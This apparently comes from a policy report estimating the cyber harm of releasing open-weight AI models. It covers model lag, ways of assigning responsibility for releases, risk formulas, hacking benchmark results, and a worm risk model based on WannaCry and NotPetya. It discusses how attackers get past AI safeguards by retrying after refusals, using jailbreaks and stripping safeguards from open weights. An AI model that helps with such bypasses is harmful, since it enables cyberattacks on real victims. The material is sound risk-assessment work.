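| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
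| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

In these assessments, the open-weight models' own safeguards did little to stop testers from using them for attacks.

### Why the measurements disagree

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven on its networks. Testers also disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four in hacking, but Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, which is shorter than Barry's figure for hacking. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the filters on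 American models had left few exploits for Moonshot's model to learn from.

A model's measured ability also depends on the test settings. Researchers at Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human, and found open models about 5.7 months behind. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, when they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex five times as much text to work with on each task, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A tester with a small budget could therefore rank two models differently from an attacker with a large one.

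The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026) compared general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because each day without a better open model adds a day to the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, identifies a further bias. The first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models benefit from this luck more often, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

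A developer, however, needs to forecast when someone will match the model it is about to release, and the published figures describe how long open models took to match older closed ones. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large gains that closed models had made that spring. Z.ai could not predict its own progress either, and wrote on its model page for *GLM-5.3* that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

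Even so, the disagreement about the lag matters less than the much larger uncertainty about yearly harm. In the $6 billion example, a four-month lag means $2 billion of added harm and a seven-month lag means $3.5 billion. The risk model's estimates of yearly harm differ by a factor of ten, from $1 billion to $10 billion.

All these lags compare open models with closed ones, which is the right comparison for a leading closed developer considering whether to publish its weights. For a developer that already trails the leaders, the relevant lag is the time until another open model matches its own. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July, about six weeks later. If Kimi K3 had been a full substitute, GLM-5.2 would have added only about $0.7 billion of harm in the example. Kimi K3 was an imperfect substitute,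 partly because it needs far more hardware than most attackers have.

### When five developers each add nothing

Every developer can excuse a release by arguing that a rival will soon release a similar model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen their defences instead. That may be sound advice for governments, but it is less convincing as a reason for any particular developer to publish a model.

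Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and releasing one or all of them would lead to $6 billion of harm in the next year. Each developer reasons that the other four will release anyway, so its own release adds no harm. All five then release their models, and none of them has counted the resulting $6 billion of harm.

The calculation's first mistake is to treat a guess about the other four developers as a certainty. If each of them has a 90% chance of releasing, independently of the rest, the fifth developer's release adds less than $1 million of harm on average. At 50% it adds $375 million, and at 20% almost $2.5 billion. Developers also watch one another, so if one holds back, the others may become less likely to release.

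But when the other releases are certain, the individual calculation is correct, because no single developer could have prevented the harm by acting differently. It may still be the wrong calculation to make, and there are several alternatives.

| Comparison | Harm assigned to each developer | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|
| Its release against the other four going ahead | $0 | $0 |
| Its release against the tools available on a fixed earlier date | $6 billion | $30 billion |
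| All five releases against none | No individual figure | $6 billion |
| The joint harm, divided equally | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |

A *fixed baseline* compares every release with the tools that existed on some earlier date. It counts the same $6 billion five times, so it is a poor guide to what one developer could prevent, but it does catch small additions that accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than $1 billion a year to what is already available, and ten successive models each add $0.6 billion. All ten pass, though together they add $6 billion. Against a fixed baseline, the second model would bring the total to $1.2 billion and break the limit. The choice of baseline can also make real releases look small or large. In Z.ai's figures, Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored another 22 points higher than Kimi K3, all within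 about ten weeks. A baseline that moves with each release would record two separate gains of 8 and 22 points and not the total of 30.

A fixed baseline goes out of date. Once copies of a model are on thousands of computers, anyone who compares the next release with a world without those copies will blame its developer for harm that nobody can now undo.

A *joint baseline* compares what happens if all the developers release their models with what happens if none does. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this kind of comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This group would exclude a sixth developer with a much weaker model, because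 the harm would not depend on that developer's choice.

Halstead and Righetti use both kinds of comparison. To estimate the benefit of safeguards, they asked forecasters to imagine that every comparable model was proprietary and that open models had not improved since August 2024. No developer could bring about that world alone, so the forecasts are about what all developers could achieve together. The 6-to-12-month rule is instead about what one company can achieve while others carry on. A joint baseline suits a government or an industry agreement, which can influence many releases at once. It gives a lone developer little guidance, because holding back while the other four publish still prevents nothing.

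*Shared responsibility* divides the joint harm among the developers. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, assigns each developer the harm its release adds, averaged over every possible order of release. Five identical developers are each assigned $1.2 billion. When releases come at different times, the harm in each period is split among the developers whose models are out. In the earlier case of a rival who arrives after five months, the first developer is assigned all of the first $2.5 billion and half of the $3.5 billion that follows in the rest of the year, for a total of $4.25 billion. The rival is assigned the other $1.75 billion. Under the individual calculation, the first developer would be assigned $2.5 billion and the rival nothing.

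Making developers pay these shares would change what they do, even though the shares do not measure what any one developer could have prevented. Suppose each of the five expects to earn $1 billion from releasing. A developer that ignores the harm, or counts only the harm its release adds when the other four also release, will go ahead. If it has to pay an equal share of the $6 billion in harm, it will lose money however many others release, because its share is $6 billion if it releases alone and $1.2 billion if all five do. All five would therefore hold back. This requires a good estimate of the harm and someone with the power to collect the payments.

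## Estimating expected harm from cyber misuse

The $6 billion a year in the earlier examples was invented. To replace it with a real estimate, analysts break the harm into parts that somebody may know something about. For one kind of attack, such as ransomware against small firms,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success.

They do this for each kind of attack and add up the results. Doing the whole sum twice, with AI and without it, and subtracting gives the harm that AI adds:

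added harm = Σ (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *L*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *L*₀)

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the loss when it does. The subscript 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it, and Σ sums over all kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. With AI, they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected harm rises by $250 million to $450 million. The increase in attempts alone would have added $100 million, and the higher success rate alone would also have added $100 million. The other $50 million comes from the higher success rate on the 5,000 additional attempts.

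Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three factors is three times too high, the product is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, times too high, and an estimate of $450 million should be about $17 million. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each factor typically has a threefold error, the product typically has an error of a little under sevenfold. The estimate of added harm is even more sensitive to error because it is the damage with AI minus the damage before it. If the success rate with AI were 1.33% instead of 3%, the 15,000 attempts would do $200 million of damage, the same as before, and the added harm would be zero.

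### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed attempt to fill in this formula comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. The method has six steps:

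1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers sorted attacks by attacker, target and technique, and favoured those that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. The nine range from phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the loss per success.
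3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the harm when attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task.
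6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers split it into stages, such as getting in, gaining more privileges and moving to other machines. They then multiplied the probabilities of passing each stage, given success at the one before. This method assumes that an attack follows a single path and ends at the first failure, but a real intruder may fail only partly or find another route.

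Their example is ransomware against small businesses. In the baseline, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $0.8 million. The expected harm is about $102 million a year. Attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often keep quiet, so even these baseline figures mix scattered public data with expert judgement.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part in the fifth step. For every factor and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. One scenario required 50 such sets of answers per expert, which took weeks or months, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small businesses.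 For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The computer picks an expert, randomly draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Each run uses one expert's values because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect bigger losses, and mixing answers from different people would hide that connection.

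### Where the experts and the language model disagreed

The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI could already personalise messages and gather information about victims. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the language model's uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the most likely loss from an attack is $1 million, with a possible range of zero to $10 million. Under the simulation's formula, the average loss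 is $2.3 million. If the range shrinks to between zero and $2 million, the average drops to $1 million, although the most likely loss hasn't changed.

Both human experts and the language model made estimates for the small-business scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of losses, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The gap widened when the simulation multiplied the estimates together, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on the language model, so their totals may be too low.

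The human answers are an unreliable standard, though. One expert's estimate for the world with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. The experts also disagreed more about quantities on harder tasks, where a forecast would be most useful. Nobody has measured the real values, so the comparison can't show whose estimates were closer.

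Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They offer the results for comparing scenarios and setting priorities, but even these uses need some care because the narrow ranges lowered the averages more in some scenarios than in others.

### How much cybercrime costs

SaferAI built its baselines one scenario at a time, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from the cost of all cybercrime and divides it among kinds of attack. For the total, it uses an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on 27 earlier ones and combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity.

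Losses reported to the police are far smaller. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. The $500 billion figure is 30 times as large, but the two measure different things. The FBI counts only what victims report to it, while the $500 billion figure covers the whole world and includes the costs of response and defence. The larger figure leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations because these are hard to measure.

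If an analyst assumes that AI raises cybercrime by 10%, the added harm is $50 billion with one of these totals and $1.7 billion with the other. The smaller figure is certainly too low, because many victims never report anything. But the 90% interval for the larger one spans a tenfold range, even before accounting for uncertainty about AI's effect.

### The Last Ones and what came after it

To measure how often AI succeeds at a whole attack, Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function.

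| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

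The first five rows come mainly from Anterola and colleagues. AISI reported the later GPT-5.5 score and explained that the later Mythos Preview score came from a newer version of the model. The last row is from UK AISI and CAISI.

With only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. As in other hacking tests, scores also rise with the number of tokens (fragments of words) a model may use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. GPT-4o was tested at the lower limit and the other models at the higher one, so the table somewhat overstates the progress since 2024.

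AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

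Zero Energy took five months to build, and the head of AISI had expected it to last much longer. When a model passes a test every time, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger one. Such a test is called *saturated*, which is a serious problem for any estimate that converts test scores into harm. SaferAI's calculations used models that solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, so further progress in hacking could hardly raise an estimate based on Cybench. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench for this reason and preferred The Last Ones, on which the best average they knew of was 22 steps. Their paper is dated 20 July, three days before UK AISI and CAISI published the average of 28.5 steps.

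A model with a perfect test score can still fail in real attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on one group of network attack tasks and another on finding and exploiting flaws, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and scored only 52% on avoiding detection. Putting its chance of success at 100% would therefore be too high for well-defended companies, though perhaps not by much for a small clinic with old software.

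### Scaling harm by form of release

To convert a test score into dollars, Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. They assume that AI leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the additional ones succeed. This adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. For ransomware against large firms, they use a success rate of 60% because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that public access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year.

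They then multiply this harm by an *exposure scalar*, a number set for each form of release. It is 1 for public access. For other forms, it depends on which attackers can get in, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often the developer fails to notice, plus an allowance for leaks.

| Form of release | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
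| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Gated access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, the multiplier depends on the attacker. Under gated access, the multiplier is lowest for amateurs, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

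The same arithmetic gives a target for safeguards. To reduce expected harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a threshold taken from laws on catastrophic damage, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The target would be about 7% if the cybercrime total were $100 billion, and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

No published figure shows whether a developer meets such a target, and the nearest is a refusal rate. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whose request is refused can try again. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would succeed 59% of the time. Later tries may be harder, though, because OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that it considers risky.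 Nobody knows how to convert a refusal rate, which is a share of requests, into a share of the damage like the 1.5%.

### Which inputs are assumptions

Of the main inputs, only the $500 billion total and the scores on The Last Ones come from outside measurements. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rest themselves. They picked the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. They also used their own judgement to set the increases in attempts and the exposure multipliers, and they warn against basing release decisions on them without independent checks.

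Even the link to The Last Ones is uncertain. The paper also estimates the chance of completing an attack on a large firm by multiplying the chances of success at seven stages, each between 50% and 90%. The result is 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the test, and the paper leaves the discrepancy unresolved. Using 8.4% would reduce the estimate of added harm from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

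The measured ability also has little effect on the total. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and similar attacks by less skilled criminals, and that part would be nearly the same for a model that never completed The Last Ones. The total is measured relative to a world without AI. If such weaker models are already public, releasing Mythos Preview adds only the remaining $18 billion, and the exposure target rises from 1.5% to between 5% and 6%.

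Anterola and colleagues also make the total too low by counting only the additional attempts, which assumes that existing attackers get no better at what they already do. In the example of 15,000 attempts, their approach would count $150 million from the 5,000 new attempts, at a 3% success rate, but miss the $100 million from greater success on the original 10,000. If existing attackers also reached the higher success rates in the paper, the total would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

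Anterola and colleagues are confident in only one result, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. This holds across the whole interval for the cost of cybercrime. It would hold even if the true cost were no more than the FBI's $16.6 billion, in which case the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any noticeable effect on cybercrime would exceed it. The conclusion that gated access would add less than $1 billion is much less secure, because it would be wrong if the multipliers for gated access were a little more than three times too low.

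### Attackers who change their methods

All these calculations assume that attackers use AI to do more of what they already do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that criminals change their methods, citing Clop, a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' data and now increasingly just steals it. A risk model in which the attacker must encrypt the files would miss that change. The harm from an entirely new kind of attack is harder still to estimate, because its baseline is zero and multiplying that by any increase still gives zero.

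Adaptation may change the number of attempts more than any other factor. Both teams start from the number of attacks that human criminals make today. If an AI model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the number of attempts is limited instead by how much computing power a criminal can pay for. At $168 a run, the median cost on Zero Energy, $1 million would buy nearly 6,000 attempts. SaferAI's baseline for small-business ransomware is 2,000 attempts a year by ten groups combined. A criminal couldn't simply buy 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but could run an open-weight model without a provider's permission.

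Defenders also adapt, but neither calculation models their response in detail. Murray and colleagues left it out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero, but also calculated that if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from less skilled attackers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

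### False precision and the case for numbers

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks more certain than it is, and a reader who remembers it may forget the tenfold interval behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to present such estimates and warns that simplified risk scores can end discussion too early. SaferAI's simulation produces a range, whereas Anterola and colleagues have not yet run a simulation. Even a range can mislead, because SaferAI's experts gave ranges for averages, and people find it hard to adjust averages for rare attacks with enormous losses.

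Murray and colleagues reply that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. If an expert says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, no later event can clearly prove the expert wrong, whereas flat losses after a predicted tenfold increase would show that the risk model needs correcting. Predictions of smaller increases are harder to check. An additional $68 billion would be hard to see in a total that may be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, unless someone measured losses in the same way every year.

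Numerical estimates also let readers see where people disagree without waiting for the damage. Both teams published a baseline for ransomware against smaller firms, and the two baselines differ by a factor of more than 500.

| Factor, without AI | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 20% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.55 million |
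| Expected harm per year | $102 million | $55 billion |

Two experts who gave only their total estimates, or who called the risk "moderate" and "severe", might not discover why they disagreed. The two estimates in the table are similar for the cost of a successful attack and differ about threefold in how often attacks succeed. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from the number of attempts. Some of that is a difference in scope, because SaferAI's scenario covers only moderately skilled groups that break in through software exposed to the internet. Researchers who want to reconcile the estimates should therefore agree on which attacks to include before counting them.

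## Rare attacks with very large losses

Both teams in the previous section estimated the harm from ransomware by multiplying the number of successful attacks by an average loss. For some attacks, nobody can estimate that average well, because much of it comes from events so rare that the records may not contain any. The clearest case in cybersecurity is a *worm*, a malicious program that copies itself between computers without further help from the attacker. Two worms released in 2017 may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever, and both could easily have been much worse.

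### Heavy tails

In the faulty keypad example, losses have a natural limit, since a burglar can carry only so much. After a few hundred burglaries, one more hardly changes the average. Losses have a *heavy tail* when a few rare events account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars is

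P(loss > *x*) = 1/*x*^α

The *tail index*, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare. A lower index means a heavier tail. The median loss is 2^(1/α) million dollars, and the mean is α/(α − 1) million when α is above 1.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million |

A typical attack costs about the same in all three rows, but the mean more than triples. At an index of 1.1, half of the $11 million mean comes from losses above $1 billion, which occur about once in 2,000 attacks. A record of 100 attacks has a 95% chance of containing no loss that large, and the losses in such a record average about $5.5 million. An analyst who used that average would underestimate the expected loss by half and could not detect the error from the record.

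The analyst could estimate the index instead, but the standard error of that estimate is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 100 losses and a true index of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3. That range covers every row of the table, as well as indices of 1 or lower, at which the mean is infinite. Telling 1.1 from 1.05 would take about 2,000 attacks, and attackers and software would have to stay the same while the analyst collected the data. Halstead and Righetti use a dataset that lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. They would not be surprised if its damage figures from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more.

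Losses from worms tend to have heavy tails because worms spread exponentially. Suppose infections double at a steady rate, damage is proportional to infections, and defenders are equally likely to stop the worm at any moment. The final losses then follow a Pareto distribution. Its index is 1.05 if defenders have a 52% chance of stopping the worm before it next doubles, and 1.2 if they have a 56% chance. Nobody could measure that difference of four percentage points in advance, yet it changes the mean loss from $21 million to $6 million.

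### The leaked exploits of 2017

Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year finding a flaw in a Windows file-sharing feature and writing an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. The agency used the exploit for espionage for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

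On 12 May, North Korean hackers launched WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to get into computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 machines in about seven hours. A security researcher then noticed that the worm checked a meaningless web address before encrypting anything, and stopped if the address was live. Registering the address for a small fee prevented most of the further damage. The attackers' accounts received only about $250,000.

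Russian hackers launched NotPetya on 27 June 2017. They planted it in accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and it spread through each firm's network with EternalBlue and another leaked exploit. It also collected passwords from infected computers, which let it reach machines already patched against those exploits. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files. The worm reached foreign companies, including the shipping company Maersk, through their Ukrainian offices, and it damaged firms in Russia too. Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup machine in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

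Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage and WannaCry $1–4 billion. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight large firms and $7.3 billion at their customers. The study left out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred, but it also counted as losses some sales that may have gone to rival firms. For WannaCry, the best guess of $1 billion comes from scaling up the costs to English hospitals, and Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in it.

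They also think that modest changes to either worm could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. The makers of WannaCry could have left out the check that stopped it. NotPetya could have spread between networks, as WannaCry did, instead of only within them. Either worm could have used a flaw that had no patch.

Estimates of the damage a worldwide attack could have caused range from $50 billion to $3.9 trillion. NotPetya reportedly destroyed 5% of the computers in Ukraine, and replacing 5% of the world's roughly 2 billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Ukraine's finance minister put the damage at 0.5% of national income, and the same share of world income would be $408 billion. WannaCry infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for another 13 hours on unpatched machines, WannaCry would have infected 444 million computers and cost $3.9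 trillion.

Halstead and Righetti reject loss estimates in the trillions of dollars because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines, and defenders would have had time to disconnect theirs. A company that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are infected also loses little more when the rest are infected. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a global worm costs between $85 billion and $193 billion. Because security has improved since 2017, they treat about $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

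WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 to destroy or encrypt data and cost at least $1 billion. Their combined cost of $11 billion averages between $0.6 billion and $0.7 billion a year from 2009 to 2025. If nobody had found the web address that stopped WannaCry from spreading, and WannaCry had cost $100 billion, the average would be ten times as high.

### GovAI's scenario and risk model

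In a study for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti examine how much AI would raise the risk from such worms if it let many more people build exploits like EternalBlue, which they call *elite exploits*. An elite exploit requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. In their scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to leading AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The models have open weights and no safeguards.

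They focus on the exploit because they think it is what most would-be attackers lack. Brokers pay $1–7 million for one, while the part of a worm that encrypts files sells for about $1,000. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers often launched worms that spread widely, such as ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000. Email filters and regular patching ended this, and the two big worms since 2009 both followed within months of the leak. Many amateurs also had the leaked exploits, but none launched a comparable worm before most people had installed the patch. So the rest of the work must also be difficult, unless AI helps with it too.

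The risk model divides attackers into five classes. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are able to launch a worm by the chance that at least one would want to. If *p*ᵢ is the result for class *i*, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage. The model covers only the first major worm, since a disaster might lead people to improve their defences or inspire imitators. Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, without further progress in AI, are as follows:

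| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State with a team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| Leading state with a team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

Most of those who would release a worm can't build one, and the states with the ability seldom want to use it. Together, the figures give about a 4% chance of a major worm each year, almost all of it from states. AI that could write elite exploits would remove the main obstacle for people who want to release a worm. If that ability were widely available, the risk model's estimate of expected damage from the first worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

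Leaving out any benefit to defenders pushes this estimate too high, but the risk model also pushes it too low by treating everyone in a class as equally able. An 8% chance that a professional hacker can build the rest of the worm becomes an 8% chance that all of them can. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, and if their abilities vary, some of them can almost certainly do it. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to use a separate figure for the number of attackers.

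### What the survey found

The survey had two waves, one in July and August 2025 and one in December 2025 and January 2026. Of 33 people invited, 21 answered in the first wave and 17 in the second. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, people with high scores in forecasting tournaments. The rest were cybersecurity experts, eight in the first wave and only four in the second. Halstead and Righetti had recruited experts who were easy to reach, and respondents could not discuss their answers with one another.

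Respondents in the first wave estimated the overall risk directly, as well as the parts of the risk model. According to Halstead and Righetti's summary, the estimated chance of a very costly worm roughly tripled in the AI scenario, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, no AI progress | Experts, AI scenario | Superforecasters, no AI progress | Superforecasters, AI scenario |
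|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

When damage has a heavy tail, its expected value can depend heavily on one small probability. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of damage, and the median expert gave 0.095% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. An answer of 0.01% would have added about a tenth as much, and few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart.

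Halstead and Righetti find the totals without AI progress implausible because they are at least ten times the estimate based on past losses. Past losses are a weak guide, since a short record of heavy-tailed losses usually makes the average look too low. The poor fit between the experts' answers and the $150 billion upper limit is a better reason for doubt. A 12% chance of one worm at that limit gives an expected damage of $18 billion, so nearly every major worm would have to be close to the worst case for the expected damage to reach $15 billion.

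The survey also compared unrestricted open weights with two other policies. Under one, all leading models stayed on their developers' servers, with trained refusals and protection against jailbreaks. Under the other, selected defenders could use an unrestricted version for four months before its weights became public. The defenders were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

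Respondents expected safeguards to stop mostly individual hackers, because skilled groups could get around them or steal the weights. Several doubted that four months would be long enough to find and patch so many flaws. Some added that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit.

The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's ability level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029, although the body of the report puts both dates a year later. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to exploit a set of flaws in Firefox. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. None of Anthropic's published examples met every condition for an elite exploit, and they were produced by specialists with large computing budgets. But Halstead and Righetti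 could not rule out that an open-weight model at the level of Mythos would fulfil their scenario. Such a model may now exist, since AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. Nobody has published results from the scenario's test, which would measure what moderately skilled hackers can do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

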